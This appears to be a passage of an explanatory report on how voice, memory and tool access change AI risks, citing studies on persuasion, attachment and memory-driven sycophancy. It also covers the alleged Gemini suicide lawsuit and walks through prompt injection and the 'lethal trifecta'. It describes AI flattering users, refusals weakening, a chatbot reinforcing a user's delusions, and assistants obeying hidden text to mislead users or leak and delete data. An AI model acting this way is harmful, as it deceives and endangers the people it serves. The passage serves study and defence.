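The experiment shows that an AI caller can get information out of people in a role-play. It can't show whether the AI did better than an email or worse than an experienced criminal, because no participants received the same requests by email or took calls from a human fraudster. This lack of a comparison is the largest gap in its evidence on what a voice adds. Its clearest result concerns labour. The system held 720 conversations without a human caller, and the researchers estimate that an attacker would pay about 39 cents per fraudulent call.

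### Persuasion

Phone fraud succeeds if the victim hands over one piece of information, even when she has no strong feelings about the caller. It is less clear that a voice helps to change someone's opinion.

OpenAI tested how persuasive GPT-4o was in speech and text. For speech, it surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. They either listened to a recorded clip of an AI or a human, or held a conversation with one, and OpenAI measured the effect on which party they would hypothetically prefer. The AI clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and the AI conversations had 65% of that of the human conversations. A week later, OpenAI measured an effect of 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips.

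For text, OpenAI compared AI-written articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The AI was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it did better in three of twelve cases. Based on these results, OpenAI rated the model's text as medium risk for persuasion, only just above the threshold, and its voice as low risk.

The two tests measured different outcomes and compared GPT-4o with different competition, so we can't conclude from them that speech made it less persuasive. A person talking live may be harder to beat than a written article. The same problem affects any comparison with the typed experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI beat champion debaters. Those experiments also used models about two years newer.

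#### Voice against text

A fairer test gives people the same message as text and as speech. *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025) did this with 212 people, who talked to a chatbot that recommended a camera. One version used text, one used a standard synthetic voice, and one used a voice whose prosody (rhythm, stress and intonation) matched what the listener did and didn't already know. People naturally speak this way. After mentioning a camera, they stress the next new detail about it rather than the word "camera".

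The voice with matched prosody gave people a better opinion of the brand than text did, apparently because it sounded more human and made the recommendation feel more personal. Earlier comparisons of text and voice had mixed results, perhaps partly because the quality of the speech varied. If so, older experiments with flat synthetic voices may understate the effect of current speech models. But liking a camera brand slightly more after one conversation is a much smaller shift than changing one's mind about immigration, and the study divided only 212 people among three versions.

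#### Would speech slow the AI down?

In the typed experiments, the AI's lead seemed to depend on its fast, dense replies, which averaged 294 words. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, one such reply would take

294 ÷ 150 = 1.96 minutes,

or nearly two minutes. A typical conversation in those experiments lasted 14 minutes. If the AI spoke for half of that time, it could say about 1,050 words, which is fewer than four of its usual replies.

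Few people would listen to a two-minute answer on the telephone anyway. In about half of the calls in the phishing experiment, the AI's replies averaged more than 15 seconds. Fifteen seconds is only about 38 words at the same speaking rate, but one participant found the caller "too wordy".

Switching from typing to speech might help human persuaders. The debaters needed about 95 seconds to type a 54-word message that they could say in about 22 seconds, though they would still need some of the time saved to think. Since the AI lost its lead when researchers limited the length and speed of its messages, speech might also remove much of that lead.

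This inference is untested. Hackenburg and colleagues studied only typed conversations, so their results contain no direct evidence about speech. A voice might make up for the lost claims by sounding warm or confident, and a listener can't easily go back and check a sentence she has just heard.

The inference also applies only to changes of opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, and found that the combinations that changed attitudes most were not those that changed behaviour most. How much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with how much their attitudes changed (0.87), but information did not seem to drive what they did. If the same is true of speech, a slower and less informative AI could become worse at changing people's opinions but remain just as good at getting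 them to act, which is what matters to a fraudster.

### Attachment

When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, it worried that a humanlike voice would encourage people to treat the model as a person. Some early testers spoke to the model as if they had bonded with it, saying things such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI considered these remarks harmless but wanted to study what would happen over longer periods. It suggested that talking to the model might help lonely people, but might also harm healthy relationships if users felt less need for human company.

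OpenAI then helped to test this in a four-week trial with the MIT Media Lab. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions:

- ordinary ChatGPT, in text only
- a neutral voice with a more professional manner
- an engaging voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive

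They also assigned participants to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. At the end they measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which means excessive or compulsive use that causes harm.

The results did not support the simplest version of OpenAI's worry. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those who used either voice were slightly less lonely, less emotionally dependent and less prone to problematic use than those who used text. The largest difference, in emotional dependence, was still small. Emotional dependence was lowest with the engaging voice, which one might expect to be the riskiest.

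Voice's advantage over text disappeared among people who used the chatbot more each day. Heavy users of the neutral voice spent less time with other people and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. Across all versions, people who used the chatbot for longer were lonelier and more dependent on it.

#### Why text might do worse

Participants who typed revealed more about themselves than those who spoke. Fang and colleagues suggest this may be because typing is more private, especially when other people are nearby. The text version also replied with more emotion. About 47% of its messages expressed empathy, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one.

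These differences limit the trial as a test of voice. The researchers gave the two voices special instructions, which changed the content of the replies as well as the sound. The trial therefore compared three different products, and it doesn't show what would happen if people read or heard the same words.

The link between heavy use and loneliness is also hard to interpret, because participants chose how long to talk. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or loneliness may have led them to use the chatbot more. Because every participant used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether people would have been better or worse off without one.

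Comparing people at equal levels of use also leaves out any harm a voice causes by keeping them talking for longer. Participants spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. However, some of the extra time may arise only because a reply takes longer to hear than to read.

Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, and most participants had never used a companion chatbot, one designed to act as a friend or partner. The trial is reasonable evidence that adding a voice does not quickly make typical adults dependent on a chatbot, but weak evidence about someone who talks to one for several hours every night.

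#### A second look at the same trial

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the same trial to examine whether people would rather talk to AI or humans about personal matters. Over the four weeks, preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. Because the paper analyses the same participants, it is not an independent replication. It focuses on the topic of conversation and leaves the comparison of voice and text to a supplement.

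The same paper includes two new experiments in which people described a recent emotional experience in a typed, five-minute conversation. Right afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The experiments measured only these immediate stated preferences, but they suggest that text alone can start to shift people's preferences.

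Emotional reliance remains difficult to control in the newest voice models. OpenAI tested GPT-Live-1 on difficult examples from real voice conversations and scored the safety of its replies from 0 to 1. On emotional reliance, it scored 0.82 and the older voice model scored 0.88, a difference that was not statistically significant. On examples OpenAI wrote itself, the score rose from 0.72 for the older model to 0.91 for GPT-Live-1. OpenAI notes that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that users may keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer. Attachment is also most likely to develop under those conditions.

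### Does a spoken request get past refusals?

A voice could also increase harm indirectly, if a model that refuses a typed request agrees to the same request when it is spoken. OpenAI checked this for GPT-4o by converting its written safety tests into speech. The main version of the system card reports that 95% of replies were safe for text and 93% for audio. The web edition gives higher scores, 99% for text and 100% for audio, but speech made little difference in either version.

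The test used clear synthetic speech, but real calls are less clear. OpenAI saw anecdotal evidence that the model's safety behaviour weakened with background noise, echoes, poor sound quality or interruptions while it was speaking. At the time, OpenAI had no fully developed safeguard against this.

Speech also gives a model information that typed text does not contain. A voice can reveal who is speaking, and listeners may use it to guess at the speaker's background or health. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices, which raised its rate of correct refusals from 83% to 98%.

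The GPT-Live models did much better than the older voice models on most of OpenAI's newer tests. On real requests for help with illicit behaviour, the score rose from 0.74 to 0.97. Some of this improvement may come from the choice of examples, because OpenAI built the test around cases the older models had handled poorly. The scores also compare voice models only with each other, so they don't show whether any of them is safer than a text chatbot.

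#### What OpenAI concluded about serious risks

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model could cause severe harm. In 2024 the framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o's voice "doesn't meaningfully increase Preparedness risks".

That conclusion is plausible, but OpenAI based it mostly on tests with text and images, and persuasion was the only category it also tested in audio. A voice seems unlikely to help a model write malicious code, so the missing audio tests may not matter much. But the categories did not include telephone fraud or emotional reliance, where a voice seems most likely to make a difference.

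By July 2026, persuasion was no longer among the risk categories OpenAI used to assess its models. OpenAI assessed the two GPT-Live voice models for biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and judged that neither could plausibly reach its "High" level in any of these without OpenAI's other models. It based its cybersecurity judgment partly on the fact that the voice models cannot run code and have little access to tools of their own. OpenAI plans to reassess the safeguards before giving the voice models more access to tools.

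## What does memory across conversations add?

A chatbot without memory starts every conversation with no information about the user. With memory, it can use what the user said last week or last year. Researchers have studied whether this makes a model too agreeable, weakens its refusals, or helps it persuade a particular person. Stored information can also cause harm because it persists, if a private fact turns up in the wrong place or a hostile instruction stays in the system.

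### How a chatbot remembers

Whatever a chatbot remembers about a user has to go back into the model as text. There are three main ways to do this, and a product can combine them:

- **Saved notes.** Software extracts short statements about the user from past conversations, such as "is vegetarian", and adds them to the model's instructions when a new conversation begins.
- **Retrieval.** Software searches past chats, or notes made from them, for material related to the new message and inserts only what it finds.
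- **Long context.** The harness gives the model the earlier conversation in full. Some models can take in more than a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually add a fixed set of notes at the start of each conversation. ChatGPT can save a note after any message, while Claude makes its notes when a session ends. Part of this account comes from users who got the chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions, so it may be incomplete or out of date.

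The notes often reach the model as a flat list, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026). A question about a recipe may therefore arrive with a note about the user's divorce, and the model has to pick out the relevant facts. The paper proposes dividing the notes by subject so that the model uses only the part it needs.

Some agents manage their own memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents such as OpenClaw, which read and write their notes directly in ordinary text files, with no other software selecting or summarising the notes first.

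### Does memory make a model more agreeable?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists better use of memory among several changes that, when combined, may have contributed to this behavior. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

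*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges took their everyday questions to a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 messages each.

The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts. They adapted these from posts on the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues had used, choosing ones where the forum had blamed the writer. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation, and with a short memory profile that a model had written from that conversation. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the writer had done something wrong.

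| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full conversation (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from. One possible reason is that only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues think this instruction may have mattered more than the facts about the user.

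Some of the effect did not depend on information about the user. When the researchers filled the context with unrelated conversations that contained no personal details, sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers had to build their own memory system because outsiders cannot test those in commercial chatbots through the developers' programming interfaces. The results therefore show that memory can make a model more agreeable, but not how much the memory systems in ChatGPT or Gemini do so.

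#### What gets lost in the notes

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found the same pattern with three commercial memory systems called Mem0, MemOS and Zep. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible mistake about science, medicine or morality, and then asked a model a question on which that mistake would lead it astray. They measured sycophancy as

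questions on which the model switched to the user's wrong answer ÷ questions it had answered correctly without any context.

GPT-5.2 originally answered about 190 of the 200 moral questions correctly. It gave up 5.7% of those correct answers (roughly 11) when it could read the whole earlier conversation. With notes from the memory systems, it gave up between 18.1% (Zep) and 41.2% (Mem0, roughly 78 answers). Mem0's notes averaged only 47 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 1.6% to 40.2%.

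The effect on science and medicine was much smaller. GPT-5.2 rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%, perhaps because a model is less likely to defer to the user on a factual question it can answer correctly. On a moral question, the model could treat a note about the user's beliefs as a request to apply her values.

The notes seem to do this by recording the user's claim but not the reply that corrected it. When the assistant had challenged the mistake in the original conversation, Zep's later sycophancy rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, but Mem0's hardly changed (43.7% to 42.1%). If the user then admitted she was wrong, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%.

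The same mechanism can also help. When the user had been right and the model initially wrong, stored notes led the model to the correct answer on 72–87% of the moral questions. Two changes to a memory system reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts: keeping the assistant's side of the conversation, and replacing the separate snippets with a summary of the whole history.

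The conversations were synthetic, and the people who checked them found the scientific ones less convincing than real chats. Still, two research groups using different tasks found that condensed notes increased agreement more than the full history did. The newer GPT-5.2 changed many of its moral answers, so GPT-5.1's stability in the advice experiment doesn't mean that OpenAI had solved the problem.

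Pulipaka and colleagues report a far higher figure, a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on their sycophancy test. However, they built the test by searching for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and kept those that also made other models fail. The result shows that almost every model has this weakness, but not how often a user would encounter it.

### Do refusals weaken?

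In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless memories make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. They gave five models the same requests with and without three retrieved memories about a user's ordinary life, such as her work and hobbies. None of the memories contained an attack.

GPT-4o's average attack success rate rose from 14.5% without memory to between 24.5% and 29.3% with it, depending on the memory system. DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 9.0% to between 21.4% and 30.9%. GPT-4o-mini, the least safe of the five models without memory, had the smallest increase, from 23.1% to between 26.8% and 29.7%.

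The increase occurred mainly when the memories matched the subject of the request. For example, adding conversations about money worries mainly affected requests about finance. Guo and colleagues conclude that a relevant memory gives the model an innocent explanation for a request it would otherwise refuse. The problem is hard to fix by storing less, because relevant memories are also the useful ones.

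An automatic classifier decided which answers were harmful, and some of the models were old by 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to current products. The comparison is otherwise well suited to the question because the version without memory used the same model and general instructions.

#### Long conversations

A long conversation can also weaken a chatbot's safeguards, even if the chatbot has no memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI conceded this after the Raine family sued, explaining in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows longer.

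One suggested explanation is that the developer's instructions lose influence as other text accumulates around them. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an experiment in which models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. *Drift No More?* (2025) instead treats drift as a process that levels off, but it covers models losing track of relevant information, not abandoning their values or safety rules.

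Starting a new conversation clears the accumulated text. Memory could undo some of that benefit if its notes carry a user's distorted belief into the new chat, as they did with simple misconceptions in Bensal and colleagues' experiments. No one has yet shown this happening with the more serious beliefs described in lawsuits.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards for users in distress. However, *DelusionEval* (2026) tested chatbots using real conversations with many turns and found that current models still showed behaviours typical of delusional spirals, in which a chatbot and a user reinforce each other's false beliefs.

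#### Memory as a safeguard

A chatbot without memory across conversations can also miss a warning sign. If a user talks on Monday about wanting to hurt someone and asks an ordinary-sounding question on Tuesday, only a system with access to both conversations can connect them.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. They are separate from its general memory. In internal tests spanning several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the rate of safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm.

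OpenAI does not give the rates before and after, so a 52% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 91%, or from 10% to about 15%. The company also designed the tests to be difficult. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat memory as purely harmful, because its effect depends on what the system records and the instructions it gives the model for using it.

### Personalised influence

Memory might also help a chatbot change a particular person's mind by choosing arguments that suit her. The evidence seems contradictory at first.

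*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received basic personal information about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of the comparisons where one side did better.

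In Hackenburg and colleagues' study of 19 models, by contrast, personal information added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. They tried three methods:

- They included the participant's initial opinion, and her written explanation of it, in the model's instructions.
- They trained models on conversations labelled with this information and nine further details, such as age and party.
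- They added all of this information to their reply-selection method.

None of these added more than one point.

The studies seem to conflict largely because they made different comparisons. The 64.4% figure compares a personalised AI with humans, so it also includes GPT-4's other advantages over them. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised AI with AI that lacked the personal information, which comes closer to measuring what memory adds. Their sample was also far larger, so they could estimate a small effect precisely.

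The type of task may matter too. A structured debate gives each side few chances to learn about the other, while people in an open conversation reveal much of what a persuader needs. A lack of personal information is a less likely explanation, because Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models more of it than Salvi and colleagues did. On balance, the larger study is better evidence that a few facts about someone add little to a single political conversation.

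Neither study tested memory as products use it. A questionnaire contains much less information about a person than months of private conversations, and a chatbot with memory can return to the same subject repeatedly. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, between 36% and 42% of the immediate persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. A system that remembered the earlier argument might be able to build on that remaining effect.

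Personalisation may be more likely to reinforce people's opinions than to change them. After the two-week experiment, Jain and colleagues had two models infer each student's political views from the conversation. The students rated 71% of GPT 4.1 Mini's descriptions and 45% of Claude Sonnet 4's as at least somewhat accurate. When a model inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations of policy moved towards the student's views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. The models used the full conversation, not saved notes, so this is only indirect evidence about memory.

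### Private facts and planted instructions

Memory stores personal information that can leak even without an attacker. Al-Tawaha and colleagues give the example of an office assistant at a medical practice that has kept notes on one diabetic patient's treatment. When another diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant retrieves those notes because they are relevant and includes the first patient's details in its reply.

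It is hard to measure whether such failures become more common as memory grows. The researchers first ran an email assistant through 1,867 messages from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations accumulated over time, but they did so even for an assistant with no memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached bankruptcy.

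To separate the two effects, the researchers saved copies of the memory at different stages and asked the same questions of each copy. They counted a violation as caused by memory only if three conditions held:

1. The reply with memory was unsafe.
2. The reply to the same question without memory was safe.
3. The unsafe content could be traced to something in memory.

With this method, the rate of violations caused by memory still rose as more ordinary material accumulated. The increase depended mainly on what the system had stored, and much less on the order the material arrived in. The agents that keep their own notes showed the same trend, and they sometimes exposed passwords or other credentials.

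Summarizing accurate records can also produce false information. In another of the researchers' examples, a system combined two employees' severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 into a general range. When a third employee asked what she would get, it told her £20,000, though nobody had promised her that amount.

The researchers chose some of their questions because those questions had caused failures in a pilot, so their rates do not show how often this happens in real offices. Chatbots without tools also use remembered information inappropriately. In Pulipaka and colleagues' test, replies to a median of 53% of the samples inappropriately used notes about an unrelated part of the user's life. Pulipaka and colleagues selected these samples to make models fail, as they did for their sycophancy result. A reply shown only to the user who supplied the information may be unwelcome, but it doesn't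 disclose the information to anyone else unless she forwards it or the system can send messages.

#### Instructions that outlast a session

A web page or email can contain hidden instructions for any model that reads it, an attack known as prompt injection. In a system without memory, the instructions disappear from the model's input when the session ends. If the system saves them to memory, they can return in later conversations, and the user may have no reason to connect the chatbot's strange behaviour with something it read weeks before.

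*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) reviews research showing that attackers can poison long-term memory, extract private information from it, or plant malicious content through ordinary interactions. It notes that these findings do not establish how common such failures are in deployed systems. Such attacks are plausible, but there is no sound basis for estimating how often they occur in consumer chatbots.

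The paper recommends that systems record where each memory came from and check doubtful memories before acting on them. This check matters most for systems that can take actions, which helps explain why a developer might launch an agent with its memory switched off.

### Gavalas v. Google

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025 after about two months of intense conversations with Google's Gemini chatbot. Fortune (2026) reported that his father sued Google for wrongful death and product liability in a federal court in California in March 2026. The allegations are unproven.

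According to The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini*, the complaint alleges that Gemini convinced Gavalas that it was conscious, that they were romantically connected, and that he had to free it. It allegedly sent him to a storage facility near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck. He drove there with knives and tactical gear, but no truck came. When he asked whether this was role-play, Gemini allegedly said it was not. The complaint alleges that Gemini later encouraged him to die so that he could join it.

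Google responded that it designs Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. The company said its models generally perform well in difficult conversations but are not perfect.

The complaint links the change in Gemini's behaviour to new features. It states that in August 2025, the month Gavalas began using the chatbot, Google introduced persistent memory and Gemini Live, a voice mode that can detect emotion. *Florida family sues Google after AI chatbot allegedly coached suicide* quotes the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, as saying that the conversations "went haywire" exactly when Gemini gained persistent memory and more sophisticated dialogue.

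Other accounts of the suit emphasise Gemini's voice feature, Gemini Live. Bloomberg Government reports the family's claim that Gemini's tone shifted after Gavalas started using the feature. The Decoder reports that the dangerous escalation came after he had activated Gemini Live and upgraded to a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The legal claims are broader than these features. According to The Indian Express, they concern missing safeguards, a failure to warn users, and a design that reinforced delusions and encouraged emotional dependence.

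Memory, voice and a new model all arrived within weeks of one another, so it is impossible to tell from the timing which of them mattered. The lawsuits by the Raine and Wan families do not isolate memory as a cause either.

Google's records could help separate them. The records might show which memories Gemini received before each important reply, and whether any contained the alleged delusion. Researchers could then replay the same messages to the same model many times, with and without the memories, and compare how often it produced the dangerous replies. They would need to do this at several points in the conversation history, because a replay cannot show what Gavalas would have written next if Gemini had answered him differently.

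To learn how memory affects users in general, a company could introduce it to randomly chosen groups at different times and compare their rates of serious incidents. The company would have to keep the model and voice features the same across groups. Serious incidents are rare, so even a very large comparison might miss a real difference.

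## What does access to tools add?

A tool lets a model's output take effect without a person carrying it out, as when the tenant's assistant began sending emails for her. Tools also bring text written by strangers into the conversation, and some strangers write it to take control of the model. When a model with tools receives a harmful request, it has to hold back the tool call as well as write a refusal, but its safety training may have covered mainly written refusals.

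### Tools that read and tools that act

A read tool returns information without changing the system it consults, as when an assistant searches the web, opens a file or looks up a bank balance. A write tool changes something outside the conversation, such as by sending a message, deleting a file or making a payment. The difference matters most after a mistake. If the tenant's assistant looks up the wrong legal deadline, she can still correct the letter unless the assistant has already emailed it, in which case she can only send another one.

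Many write actions are irreversible, so checking their consequences afterwards is too late. *SafeToolBench* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes rating tools before anyone uses them. The rating depends on how sensitive a tool's inputs are, what type of operation it performs, and how widely the damage would spread if something went wrong. By these standards, a tool that transfers money is riskier than one that checks the weather.

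Rating tools one at a time can miss dangers that come from combining them. Xia and colleagues wrote 1,200 risky instructions and tested whether four language models could recognise the danger in advance. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to download her medical report and send it to a group of co-workers. Each action is ordinary on its own, but together they would reveal her medical history to her workplace. The models did better with a method that scored the instruction, the tool and the fit between them, but they still struggled with risks that arose only from combining tools.

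The marginal risk of a write tool depends on what its user could already do. Someone who wants to send a threatening email can use her own account, so an email tool adds little except speed. The tool increases the risk of unintended harm more, because messages can be sent without her reading them first. A tool that runs code may also considerably help a malicious user who could not have written or run the code herself.

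Read tools can do harm as well. An assistant that opens a patient's record without permission breaches her privacy even if it changes nothing. A tool that fetches web pages can also send information to somebody else's server in the address it requests. But the largest risk from read tools comes from the content they bring back.

### Text written by strangers

Prompt injection can plant lasting instructions in a chatbot's memory, but it can also take effect as soon as a model reads the hidden text. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website's form runs as a command in the website's database. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that both attacks work because a system mixes trusted and untrusted content.

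A harmless example shows how this happens in the agent loop:

1. The tenant asks her assistant to compare three local plumbers.
2. The model returns a tool call asking for the first plumber's web page.
3. The harness fetches the page. It contains a line, invisible to human visitors, asking AI assistants to describe this firm as the friendliest in town.
4. The harness adds the page to the transcript, including the hidden line, and sends everything back to the model.
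5. The model writes its comparison. If it has followed the line, it calls the firm the friendliest in town, and the tenant assumes that this came from customer reviews.

The plumber only had to put a sentence on his own website. The model received that sentence and the tenant's request as one long text, and Willison argues that models cannot reliably tell which instructions matter based on their source. This weakness is more serious if the assistant has write tools, because the plumber could use a hidden line to ask it to book him as well as praise him. If the assistant reads email, an attacker can also send it instructions directly, without waiting for it to visit his page.

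Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get around a model's refusals to obtain harmful output. The victim of a prompt injection is usually a user who has done nothing unusual. Developers who confuse the two may ignore injection because they think the worst outcome is a chatbot embarrassing its maker.

#### How often do injections succeed?

A benchmark from the security company Gray Swan measures how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces results that Anthropic published alongside its model Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

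| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

With only one attempt, the attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases and against Opus 4.8 in 0.5%. An outside company made the benchmark, but these figures come from the developer whose models did best, so an independent replication would be useful.

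The same model can be much easier to attack in one setting than in another. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. But when it operated software through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. According to the same article, attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against a later model, Opus 4.8, when it browsed the web without extra safeguards, and in 0.5% with them.

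Opus 5 seems considerably better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that its largest gains in agent safety were in this area, with improvements across coding, computer use and web browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser test scenarios.

#### Repeated attempts

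A low success rate on one attempt doesn't guarantee a low rate over many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Gray Swan's strong attacks on the model, which Anthropic released in November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100.

The pattern of these figures is informative. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

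1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99,

or 99%. The actual figure of 63% suggests that the model resisted some attacks almost every time but was much weaker against others. An average success rate can therefore hide a few weak points, and an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly.

These rates don't measure how often prompt injection happens to ordinary users. Most web pages contain no hidden instructions, so the risk in everyday use is lower than in a test that attacks the model every time. But one malicious page can reach many assistants. If 100,000 of them read it and the attack works on 0.2%, it succeeds 200 times. Willison says that stopping 95% of attacks, as some products claim to do, is a failing grade in web security, because attackers can keep looking for the remaining 5%.

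Comparisons between companies are also difficult. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 tested prompt injection in only one setting, using attacks the company already knew about. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic's impressive score of 0% in 129 scenarios covers only the attacks its testers tried on one model in one kind of software.

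### The lethal trifecta

Prompt injection is most useful to a thief when a system has three features that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to send data out

The attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content to make the assistant send him the private data through the outward route. The tenant gave her assistant all three when she connected her email account. Strangers can email her, her inbox contains private messages, and the assistant can send replies.

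In his 2025 post, Willison lists 14 products in which he had seen this kind of attack since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a later case, in which the security company PromptArmor showed that a malicious web page could make Google's Antigravity coding tool collect passwords and code from a programmer's files and send them to an outside site. Many of these cases are demonstrations by researchers, which show that the theft was possible but not how many people have lost data this way.

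Companies quickly fixed almost all the problems on Willison's list, usually by closing the route that let the data out. This works because the theft needs every element. But an injected instruction can also do damage other than stealing data.

| Element removed | Why data theft fails | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The assistant can reach nothing worth stealing | An injected instruction could make it send messages or spend money |
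| Untrusted content | Strangers can't give the model instructions | The user could misuse the assistant, or the model could make a mistake |
| A way to send data out | The data can't reach the attacker | An injected instruction could make the assistant delete files or mislead the user |

One of Willison's own examples shows the gap in the last row. He imagines an email that gets an assistant to forward some of its owner's messages to a stranger and then delete the originals. Closing the outward route would stop the forwarding but not the deletion. That would require a limit on the delete tool, such as having the owner approve each use.

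It can also be hard to remove an element completely. An email assistant that can't read messages from strangers is much less useful. An assistant that can't send email can still leak data by loading an image from an attacker's website or giving the user a link to click. Willison is especially concerned about people who connect tools from several suppliers through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software. One supplier's tool may read private files while another's fetches web pages. Each supplier can secure its own tool, but only the user knows the tools have been combined.

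The trifecta is less dangerous with the most resistant models of 2026 than it was when Willison described it, because injections succeed less often against them. A tenant asking about a boiler may accept a very small risk of data theft in exchange for a useful assistant. A hospital would have more reason to remove one of the trifecta's elements, since this prevents the theft even if an attacker finds an instruction that the model obeys.

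### Refusing in words but acting anyway

Tools create a different problem when the harmful request comes from the user rather than from a stranger using prompt injection. A text chatbot that writes that it won't help has refused, but a model with tools can write the same refusal and still make the tool call.

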